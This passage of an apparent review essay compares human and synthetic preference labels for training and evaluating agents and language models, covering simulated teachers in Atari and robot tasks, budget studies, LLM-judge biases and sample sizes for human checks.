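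The contractors may not be entirely to blame for this. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for Breakout mention hitting the ball before breaking the blocks. They also tell annotators to judge only what the clip shows, a rule Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors too. In a 1.7-second clip, a hit may be the only good thing that happens.

### What the reward function leaves out

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) examined comparisons where people and a simulated teacher disagreed. The researchers themselves labelled three-second clips of simulated robots, including one called Ant finding its way through a maze. The simulated teacher sometimes chose a robot that was closer to the goal but heading the wrong way, or one that had flipped over, while the researchers chose the other robot. Disagreement was common in all the tasks, and the researchers warn that tests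 with simulated teachers can be misleading.

But seeing more of the context did not reliably produce a better agent. Kim and colleagues used two sets of recordings from the same large maze, one with hand-picked goals and one with random starting points and goals. With the hand-picked goals, the agent scored 42 when it learned from people and 23 when it learned from the simulated teacher. With the random starting points and goals, it scored 20 with people and 45 with the simulated teacher.

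Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, made the comparison with about 100 crowdworkers who had no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. The crowdworkers saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also checked some of the crowdworkers' answers against expert ones and discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy. For each of five Atari games, they collected 2,000 comparisons and trained three agents on each kind of label. The average scores were:

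| Game | Simulated teacher | Crowdworkers | Trained on the real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3.0 | 33.5 | 79.9 |
| Q\*bert | 8,171 | 11,302 | 11,013 |
| Boxing | 62.4 | 64.5 | 78.2 |
| Enduro | 189.5 | 191.5 | 196.9 |
| Pong | 18.5 | 18.6 | 14.5 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers' labels were consistently better than simulated ones, but the two practically tied in three of the five games. The difference in Q\*bert is also uncertain, because the three agents trained on simulated labels had very different scores. Breakout is the only game with a large and fairly clear difference.

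It is also the opposite of what Ibarz and colleagues found in the same game. The two experiments differed in many ways, including the learning program and the number of labels. Ibarz and colleagues' agents kept playing as they learned, while Yuan and colleagues' agents learned from a fixed set of recordings. One possible explanation is that neither player scores in many pairs of short Breakout clips, so the simulated teacher rates the clips as equal, while a person can see that one paddle reached the ball and the other missed. This information may help an agent learning from recordings. An agent that keeps playing has more chances to discover that dropping the ball leads to easy hits. Neither study tested this explanation.

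Yuan and colleagues also trained simulated cars. The cars completed their route 71% of the time with crowdworkers' labels and 63% with simulated labels. Most of the gap came from left turns at a junction, where the success rates were 70% and 52%. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the reward function behind the simulated labels, which had eight components, such as a penalty for collisions. A car that learned directly from this function completed only 53% of left turns. In one example it hit the vehicle in front, while the car that had learned from crowdworkers stopped and waited.

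### Why people do better in some tasks and worse in others

People notice things that a reward function leaves out, such as a robot facing the wrong way. This helps when those things matter for the task and the function gives little guidance, as in Enduro. When the function already describes the task well, people have less to add, and their mistakes and inconsistencies make the labels worse. Annotators who try to steer the agent can help or harm its training, because they can't easily predict what it will learn from their answers.

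People succeeded partly because of the instructions they were given. Christiano and colleagues told contractors that Ant should stand upright. Kim and colleagues told people to mark a robot down for falling or moving away from the goal, even if it was closer. A programmer could add both rules to a simulated teacher. Kim and colleagues also told people to mark down a robot that "walks abnormally", which would be harder to program. The instructions gave a couple of examples, such as using only one leg, but people can recognise many odd ways of walking that nobody has listed.

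The scoring method also favours the simulated teacher. These studies mostly judge agents by the same reward function that the simulated teacher uses to choose. If people teach a robot to walk more naturally and the function doesn't measure how it walks, the scores won't reflect the improvement. Christiano and colleagues removed one source of this bias by dropping the original robot tasks' penalty for large forces in the joints, which annotators couldn't see in the clips.

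The usual simulated teacher counts the points earned so far, but people may use a different rule, even in a simple game. In a delivery-van game studied by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, untrained participants tended to also consider how well the van was likely to do from then on.

### How a simulated teacher can reverse a ranking

Researchers often use simulated teachers to find out which of two methods is better. A difference between people and the simulated teacher does little harm to this comparison if it affects both methods equally, but a difference that favors one method can change which performs better.

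Suppose researchers test two reward models on 100 pairs of clips of robots in a maze. A simulated teacher always prefers the robot closer to the goal. Model P uses only each robot's position and predicts 95 of the teacher's choices. Model Q also uses the direction each robot is heading, so it has more to learn from the same number of labels and predicts only 90. The researchers therefore recommend model P.

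People prefer the robot that is heading for the goal. In 80 of the 100 pairs, that is also the closer robot, but in the other 20 the closer robot is going the wrong way. Model P picks the closer robot 95% of the time in both groups, so its choices match people's in 76 of the 80 pairs and only one of the 20.

| Whose choices the models predict | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated teacher | 95 | 90 |
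| People | 77 | 90 |

If model Q learned to use direction, it might still predict 90 choices correctly, and it would now be clearly better. B-Pref's imperfections wouldn't reveal the problem, because a forgetful or error-prone teacher would still judge the robots by distance alone.

Two of the studies contain reversals like this. Both compare other reward model designs with ones based on a transformer, a type of neural network that can use earlier moments in a clip. The scores below are averages over several walking and running tasks.

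| Study | Alternative to the transformer | Labels | Alternative | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Scores each moment separately | Simulated | 74.8 | 63.3 |
| | | Crowdworkers | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | Older network with a memory | Simulated | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | | Researchers | 71.0 | 83.7 |

In both cases, a researcher with only simulated labels would have rejected the transformer, and one with human labels would have chosen it.

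These results show that a reversal can happen but not how often, and neither reversal is very secure. Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other learning programs, and the reward models ranked in the same order with both kinds of label. In the program that did show a reversal, results with crowdworkers' labels and the simpler reward model varied widely between runs. On one task, the average score was 74.5 with a standard deviation of 59. Kim and colleagues' reversal depends on one task with a one-legged robot, on which the transformer did badly with simulated labels. Without that task, the transformer has the higher average with both kinds of label.

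### What so few people can show

Christiano and colleagues compared a single run with human labels to the average of three or five runs with simulated labels. Adding simulated runs would do little to make this comparison more reliable unless human runs were added too. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points from run to run. The difference between one human run and the average of five simulated runs would then have a standard deviation of about 11 points from chance alone. With 50 simulated runs, it would still be 10.1 points, but with five runs of each kind it would fall to 6.3.

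Repeating the training doesn't always solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues trained eight agents for each result, but all eight learned from the same set of human labels, which the researchers had supplied. The variation between agents therefore shows how much chance affected the training, but not how the results would have changed with different annotators, who might have known less about robots or cared about different things. Yuan and colleagues had many more annotators, but they also repeated only the training, not the labelling.

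Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) did look at differences between people. Their paper, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, introduces a way of learning from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The program takes one clip with each rating, ranks the clips by predicted reward and adjusts its predictions to bring the ranks closer to the ratings. The method's mathematical guarantees assume that people never put a clip in the wrong category. With simulated ratings, it matched or outperformed earlier methods. It also did better than White and colleagues' rating method when people rated clips for two robot tasks, although the results differed substantially between participants. Tests with a simulated teacher had therefore favoured the right method in this case, but they couldn't have shown how much the outcome depends on who gives the ratings.

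Karalus is right that a small study with people will miss a modest improvement in learning. It can still show whether people and the simulated teacher choose the same clips, and this takes much less time than training dozens of agents on human labels. Kim and colleagues needed no more than ten minutes of labelling for most of their tasks, and one to two hours for the others. If agents learn from fixed recordings, researchers can use one set of human labels to test any number of learning methods. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. For tasks this short, the price of labels is rarely a good reason to skip comparing the simulated teacher with people.

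## Human and synthetic preference data for language models

A few thousand labels on short clips are enough to train many game-playing agents and simulated robots. Language model developers want far more labels, on texts that can take minutes to read, so the price per label matters much more to them. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents.

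Two projects from 2023 made the early case for synthetic preference data as the cheaper option. *AlpacaFarm* gave researchers simulated annotators for trying out training methods cheaply. *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) used a language model's labels for the training itself. In the same year, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched people's judgements more than 80% of the time. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that this result was for English, and that Zheng and colleagues also warned that LLM judges favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers.

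*RLAIF* compared models trained on equal numbers of human and AI examples. That comparison is of little use to a buyer who could get a hundred AI examples for the price of one human example. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave each source the same budget.

### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. They took their human examples from existing datasets, mainly HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons for summaries, and hired no annotators.

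To make the synthetic examples, an 8-billion-parameter model took on a random persona and wrote either a user's side of a conversation or a Reddit post. It then wrote two answers or summaries, and a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, chose the better one.

The researchers first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, judged each trained model's output against a reference answer on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. The researchers ran everything twice.

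| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness examples | Synthetic summary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Synthetic data produced most of its gains in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Two of the models then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000 and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that data from one small generator and one labeller soon stops adding anything new for the models to learn.

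Models trained on up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3 data barely improved. With $13,000 of data, Llama and Qwen surpassed their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

On summaries, human data never caught up. For Llama, the best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before any training, and a little human data made it worse:

| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
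|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A small dataset may damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. The other two models started near zero on this task, so they had little skill to damage.

The researchers also tried spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Even with 99% spent on human data, the model got more synthetic helpfulness examples (about 12,700) than human ones (9,900). Averaged over the two runs, almost no mixture beat the better of the two sources used alone, and some did worse than both. Llama's win rate on summaries was 52% to 56% with every mixture. Banerjee and colleagues advise committing to one source, but they mixed human and synthetic data at random and didn't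 test whether human labels would add more if people labelled carefully chosen examples.

Synthetic data could be even cheaper if the judge voted once on each pair instead of 32 times. Of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data, about $16 went to generating the conversations and the rest went to the judge's votes. A single vote would lower the price per pair from a cent to about a twentieth of a cent, but it would change about 8% of the labels, since an average vote matched the majority 92% of the time.

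### The price, the texts and the judge

The $1.30 estimate is based on a 2022 red-teaming project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into giving harmful answers. Labour cost at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 examples. Banerjee and colleagues also tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60, which made little difference.

HelpSteer3 probably cost more than that. Each item contains about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At $16 an hour, paying three annotators just to read an item would cost $3.20. An overestimate would have to be very large to change the result, since 10,000 human examples would cost $1,000 only if each cost ten cents.

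A bigger problem is that the human and synthetic examples differ in their prompts and answers, as well as in who labelled them. Training begins by imitating the chosen answers. The TL;DR summaries come from 2020 or earlier, while the synthetic ones come from a model released in 2024. A model could therefore learn to write better summaries from the synthetic data even if both sets of labels were equally good.

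The results on summaries fit this explanation. Qwen did better with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data, roughly 10,000 to 20,000 summaries, than with 12,000 human examples. The price difference therefore can't account for most of that gap.

The synthetic helpfulness data also resembled the test prompts, which came from HH-RLHF. Banerjee and colleagues modelled the data on HH-RLHF, showed the generator a conversation from that dataset as a guide to format, and filtered the results to match its lengths. HelpSteer3 conversations, by contrast, are almost six times as long.

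The judge may have added to the advantage of models trained on synthetic data. Its instructions for summaries put great weight on conciseness, and these models averaged 92 tokens (word fragments) per summary, against 213 for those trained on TL;DR. Banerjee and colleagues take the synthetic-trained models' shorter outputs as a sign that length didn't win them the comparison, since LLM judges usually prefer longer answers. That inference is reasonable for helpfulness, but less so for summaries.

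The labeller and the judge may also favour the same kinds of answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested for this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write 30,000 answers. They trained small models on each set and had the same three large models compare them. Their score measures how much each judge favours the model trained on its own answers. If that judge gives its model a win rate of 62% and another judge gives the same model 38%, the average is 50%, and the first judge's rate exceeds it by 12 points, or 24% of the average.

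| Pair of generators and judges | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but both of the affected pairs include Gemini. The near-zero scores in the last row could mean that neither judge is biased, or that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, in which case each would favour the other's model as much as its own. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

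Banerjee and colleagues used a judge from a different company than the labeller's, then checked it against a second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, from the same family as the labeller. The two judges agreed on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summary comparisons, but both may still share some of the labeller's preferences.

Only people could rule it out, and the human check covered just 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one of the two authors who labelled them 72% of the time. The 95% margin of error is

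1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) = 0.124

or about 12 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 84%. On summaries the two authors agreed with each other only 60% of the time, with a margin of 14 points, which doesn't exclude coin-flipping. "As good as human agreement" is a low standard there.

Even a precise agreement rate doesn't show which way the judge errs. Suppose people prefer a model's answer to the reference in 500 of 1,000 comparisons, and the judge disagrees with them on 250. If half of the judge's errors favour the model and half favour the reference, the model's measured win rate is 50%. If all of them favour the model, it is 75%.

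Banerjee and colleagues note that their generator was small, and that a stronger one might raise the ceiling for synthetic data or reach the same ceiling at a different cost. They also note that they trained only small models, with a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, and they don't assume the results carry over to larger or proprietary models. Their results are good evidence that a team with a few hundred dollars and a small model should start with synthetic data, but much weaker evidence on whether people or models give better labels.

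### Why some human data is worse

Human datasets differed from one another about as much as they differed from synthetic data. Models trained on HelpSteer3 improved steadily as the budget grew, while training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) made all three models worse. Results for HH-RLHF fell in between, though an appendix contradicts them by saying that dataset was used only for testing.

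SHP infers preferences from Reddit votes instead of asking people to judge responses. A comment counts as better than another if it was posted later but still got a higher score. Readers vote for jokes and for comments that suit the community, and they can only vote on comments they see. The comments also read like forum posts, so a model that imitates them sounds less like an assistant.

Banerjee and colleagues tried to clean SHP. They kept only four question-and-answer forums, took one pair of comments per post and required the winning comment to have more than twice the score of the losing one. None of these steps closed the gap, which suggests that the voting itself is the problem.

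HelpSteer3's annotators followed written guidelines and compared answers from assistants, which probably helps. The answers in HelpSteer3 also come from newer models than those in HH-RLHF. A model trained to imitate HH-RLHF's chosen answers will struggle to beat test reference answers from the same source, whoever labelled them. Before paying for "human" data, buyers should therefore ask what the annotators saw, what they were told to judge and who or what wrote the answers.

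### Sending people the likely mistakes

If random mixing wastes human effort, a developer could show people only the examples that the model probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a way of finding them:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to score the same pairs.
3. The program sorts the pairs by how far the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. A large gap means the label fits the general pattern. A small or negative gap means the reward model doubts a label it learned from.
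4. The program reverses the labels with the most strongly negative gaps. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
5. The next reward model learns from the human labels, repeated four times so that they carry more weight, and from the model's most trustworthy labels. The cycle then repeats.

The researchers ran this on a random quarter of each dataset, with people labelling 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then relabelled the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. At $1.30 per label, labelling 6% of HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs (about 9,700) would cost $12,600, compared with $209,000 for all of them.

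Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the results and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare these models' answers with those of a model trained only by imitation.

| Source of labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
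| "Human" labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels on all pairs | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The last two rows differ because Xu and colleagues altered the human labels. No annotators took part in the experiment, and the program looked up existing labels instead. Before it did, the researchers trained a reward model on the full set and reversed every label that didn't match its prediction, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then treated the altered labels as correct, including when they tested accuracy.

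There is an argument for altering the labels, since both datasets contain many errors and models trained on the altered labels did better. But it makes the method's task much easier, because labels that one reward model has already corrected are bound to suit another. Real annotators would also make mistakes, and more than usual here, because the method sends them the hardest pairs. Those pairs probably take longer than average to label. If they take twice as long, labeling 6% of the pairs would take 12% of the time needed to label them all.

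Targeting doubtful pairs is still promising, and the comparison with random pairs supports it. The claimed saving of more than 90% needs testing with people who have never seen the data.

The first and last rows of the table use the same prompts and answers, and differ only in whether GPT-4o or the original human annotators chose between the answers. The two sets of labels led to almost the same win rate on TL;DR, and the human labels were 1.8 points ahead on HH-RLHF. This is a fairer comparison of labels than one that uses equal budgets but different texts, although an LLM judge decided the win rates here too.

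### Which people an LLM judge agrees with

A judge can match one group of people and fail to match another. The expert and crowdworker panels that Narayanan compared barely agreed with each other, and a 32-billion-parameter judge that scored the same summaries matched only the experts. Across four qualities, its correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, so a developer who had hired only crowdworkers would have rejected it. Increasing the judge's size 64-fold, to 32 billion parameters, raised its average correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with crowdworkers near zero.

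*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a similar pattern with two other judges, which agreed with experts more than crowdworkers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, both the judges and the crowdworkers agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

Agreement also depends on how much the question is a matter of taste. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a judge and a human annotator labelled whether an answer favoured one candidate, favoured the other or treated them equally, and they agreed on 711 of 720 items. This task is close to reading comprehension, so the result doesn't show how well the same judge would choose between two poems.

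Annotators' backgrounds matter on subjective questions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with 971 annotators who had rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. It compared the full distribution of ratings on a five-point scale, because two groups can have the same average when one gives a mix of high and low ratings and the other gives mostly middling ones.

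When given no instructions about identity, every instruction-tuned model was closer in its ratings to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones, and closer to college graduates than to people with less education. The models were about equally close to men and women. The average difference between White and Black annotators was equivalent to changing nearly a fifth of the ratings by one point.

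Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group often moved its ratings further from that group's real ratings. This happened when models were asked to answer as a Black annotator, especially when they rated offensiveness. Black annotators found comments slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the models raised their ratings by 0.039 when asked to answer as a woman. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype of the group.

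*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), an earlier study, found less cause for concern. Three models labelled four datasets, and the best predictor of whether they agreed with an annotator was how much people disagreed about the item, with demographic differences mattering less. Both findings can be true, since the difficulty of an item can affect agreement far more than an annotator's background does. But over a large dataset, errors on hard items may partly cancel out, while a small bias towards one group's preferences will not.

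Evidence is most limited for languages other than English. *Challenges and Recommendations* found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, but only 33 used them in multilingual work or in languages with little training data. Many relied on a single judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu that tested five judges in 25 languages. The average kappa, which measured the judges' consistency, was only about 0.3, and it was lower for languages with less data. This doesn't show whether speakers of those languages would agree with the judges, and those are the languages where annotators are hardest to find and synthetic labels are most tempting.

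### Simulated customers

Language models also stand in for users, who give feedback through their behavior in a conversation as well as through ratings. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested these simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using a benchmark in which an AI agent helps customers with flights and shopping. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators.

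The simulated customers were too cooperative, so the agent succeeded more often with them. They gave all their details at the start and rarely sounded unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people complained. They also rated the agent too generously, and GPT-5.1 overestimated how human it seemed by 55% of the scale. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Generally more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

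In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's success with simulated customers and with real people from different groups. They sorted 18 shopping tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, from never to always, so its average success in simulation was 50% by design. With real people, it succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between real and simulated success at each level averaged 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

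The overall success rate for Americans as a whole, 50.6%, is close to the simulated rate but hides differences between tasks. With these users, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. Chance explains part of these differences, because each level of simulated success had only three tasks, and a task that fails five times in a row may still have a real success rate of 10% or 20%. Chance doesn't explain the difference between the dialects, since Seshadri and colleagues compared both with the same simulated results.

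### How to check synthetic labels

A developer who plans to train on an LLM judge's labels should first have people label a random sample of the same pairs without seeing the judge's choices. These labels should be new because the judge's training data may include public datasets, which Occhipinti and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated their results. The sample should also be separate from any examples the developer used to improve the judge's instructions. Asking the judge for its reasons does not replace this check, since some of the models Wu tested generated justifications for choices they hadn't made.

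At least two people should label each pair, because the judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without a measure of how often people agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, and the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. That 68% may be close to the maximum. If each expert sides with the consensus 70% of the time, two experts will agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), and a judge that always sided with the consensus would agree with each expert only 70% of the time. But with only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the judge's agreement rate runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may be no better than a typical expert.

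The number of pairs depends on how precise the answer has to be. These are the margins for a judge that agrees with people 72% of the time:

| Pairs labelled | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 200 | 6 points |
| 310 | 5 points |
| 860 | 3 points |

Each group that matters needs its own sample. Spreading 300 pairs over six languages leaves 50 per language, with a margin of error of 12 points. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) used 60 pairs for each of two subjects and found that the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. With so few pairs, the judge could be ten points worse and the difference could go undetected. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* suggests collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly, which requires a first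 round of ratings to find where that happens.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone reporting such a check, including whose values the criteria reflect and whether the test included hard cases.

High agreement still doesn't make it safe to treat the judge's verdicts as human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows how a judge in "substantial agreement" with people can produce a highly significant finding that is false. A slight preference for one model's style hardly affects agreement, but over thousands of comparisons it looks like a real difference in quality. Arawjo recommends using the human labels to correct the result:

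corrected result = judge's result on all items + (people's result − judge's result on the shared sample)

Suppose the judge's labels give a win rate of 70% on 2,048 comparisons. People label a random 300 of them, and on those the win rate is 70% by the judge's labels and 60% by the people's. The corrected win rate is 60%.

The correction removes the bias, but a mediocre judge adds little precision. If the judge and the people disagree on 26% of the sample, the margin is about 6 points, slightly worse than using the 300 human labels alone. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the square of its correlation with people is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In this example the squared correlation is almost exactly 0.2, despite 74% agreement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected estimate can be more precise than human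 labels alone if the judge is accurate enough.

Finally, people should compare the trained models, because labels that look good can still produce a bad model. Annotators would see one answer from a model trained on synthetic data and one from a model trained on human data, in random order, without knowing which is which. If people prefer one model 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons on different prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting this preference. The comparisons would cost about $310 at 40 cents each, or about $1,000 at $1.30 each. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what Banerjee and colleagues' largest human dataset would cost at their own estimate.
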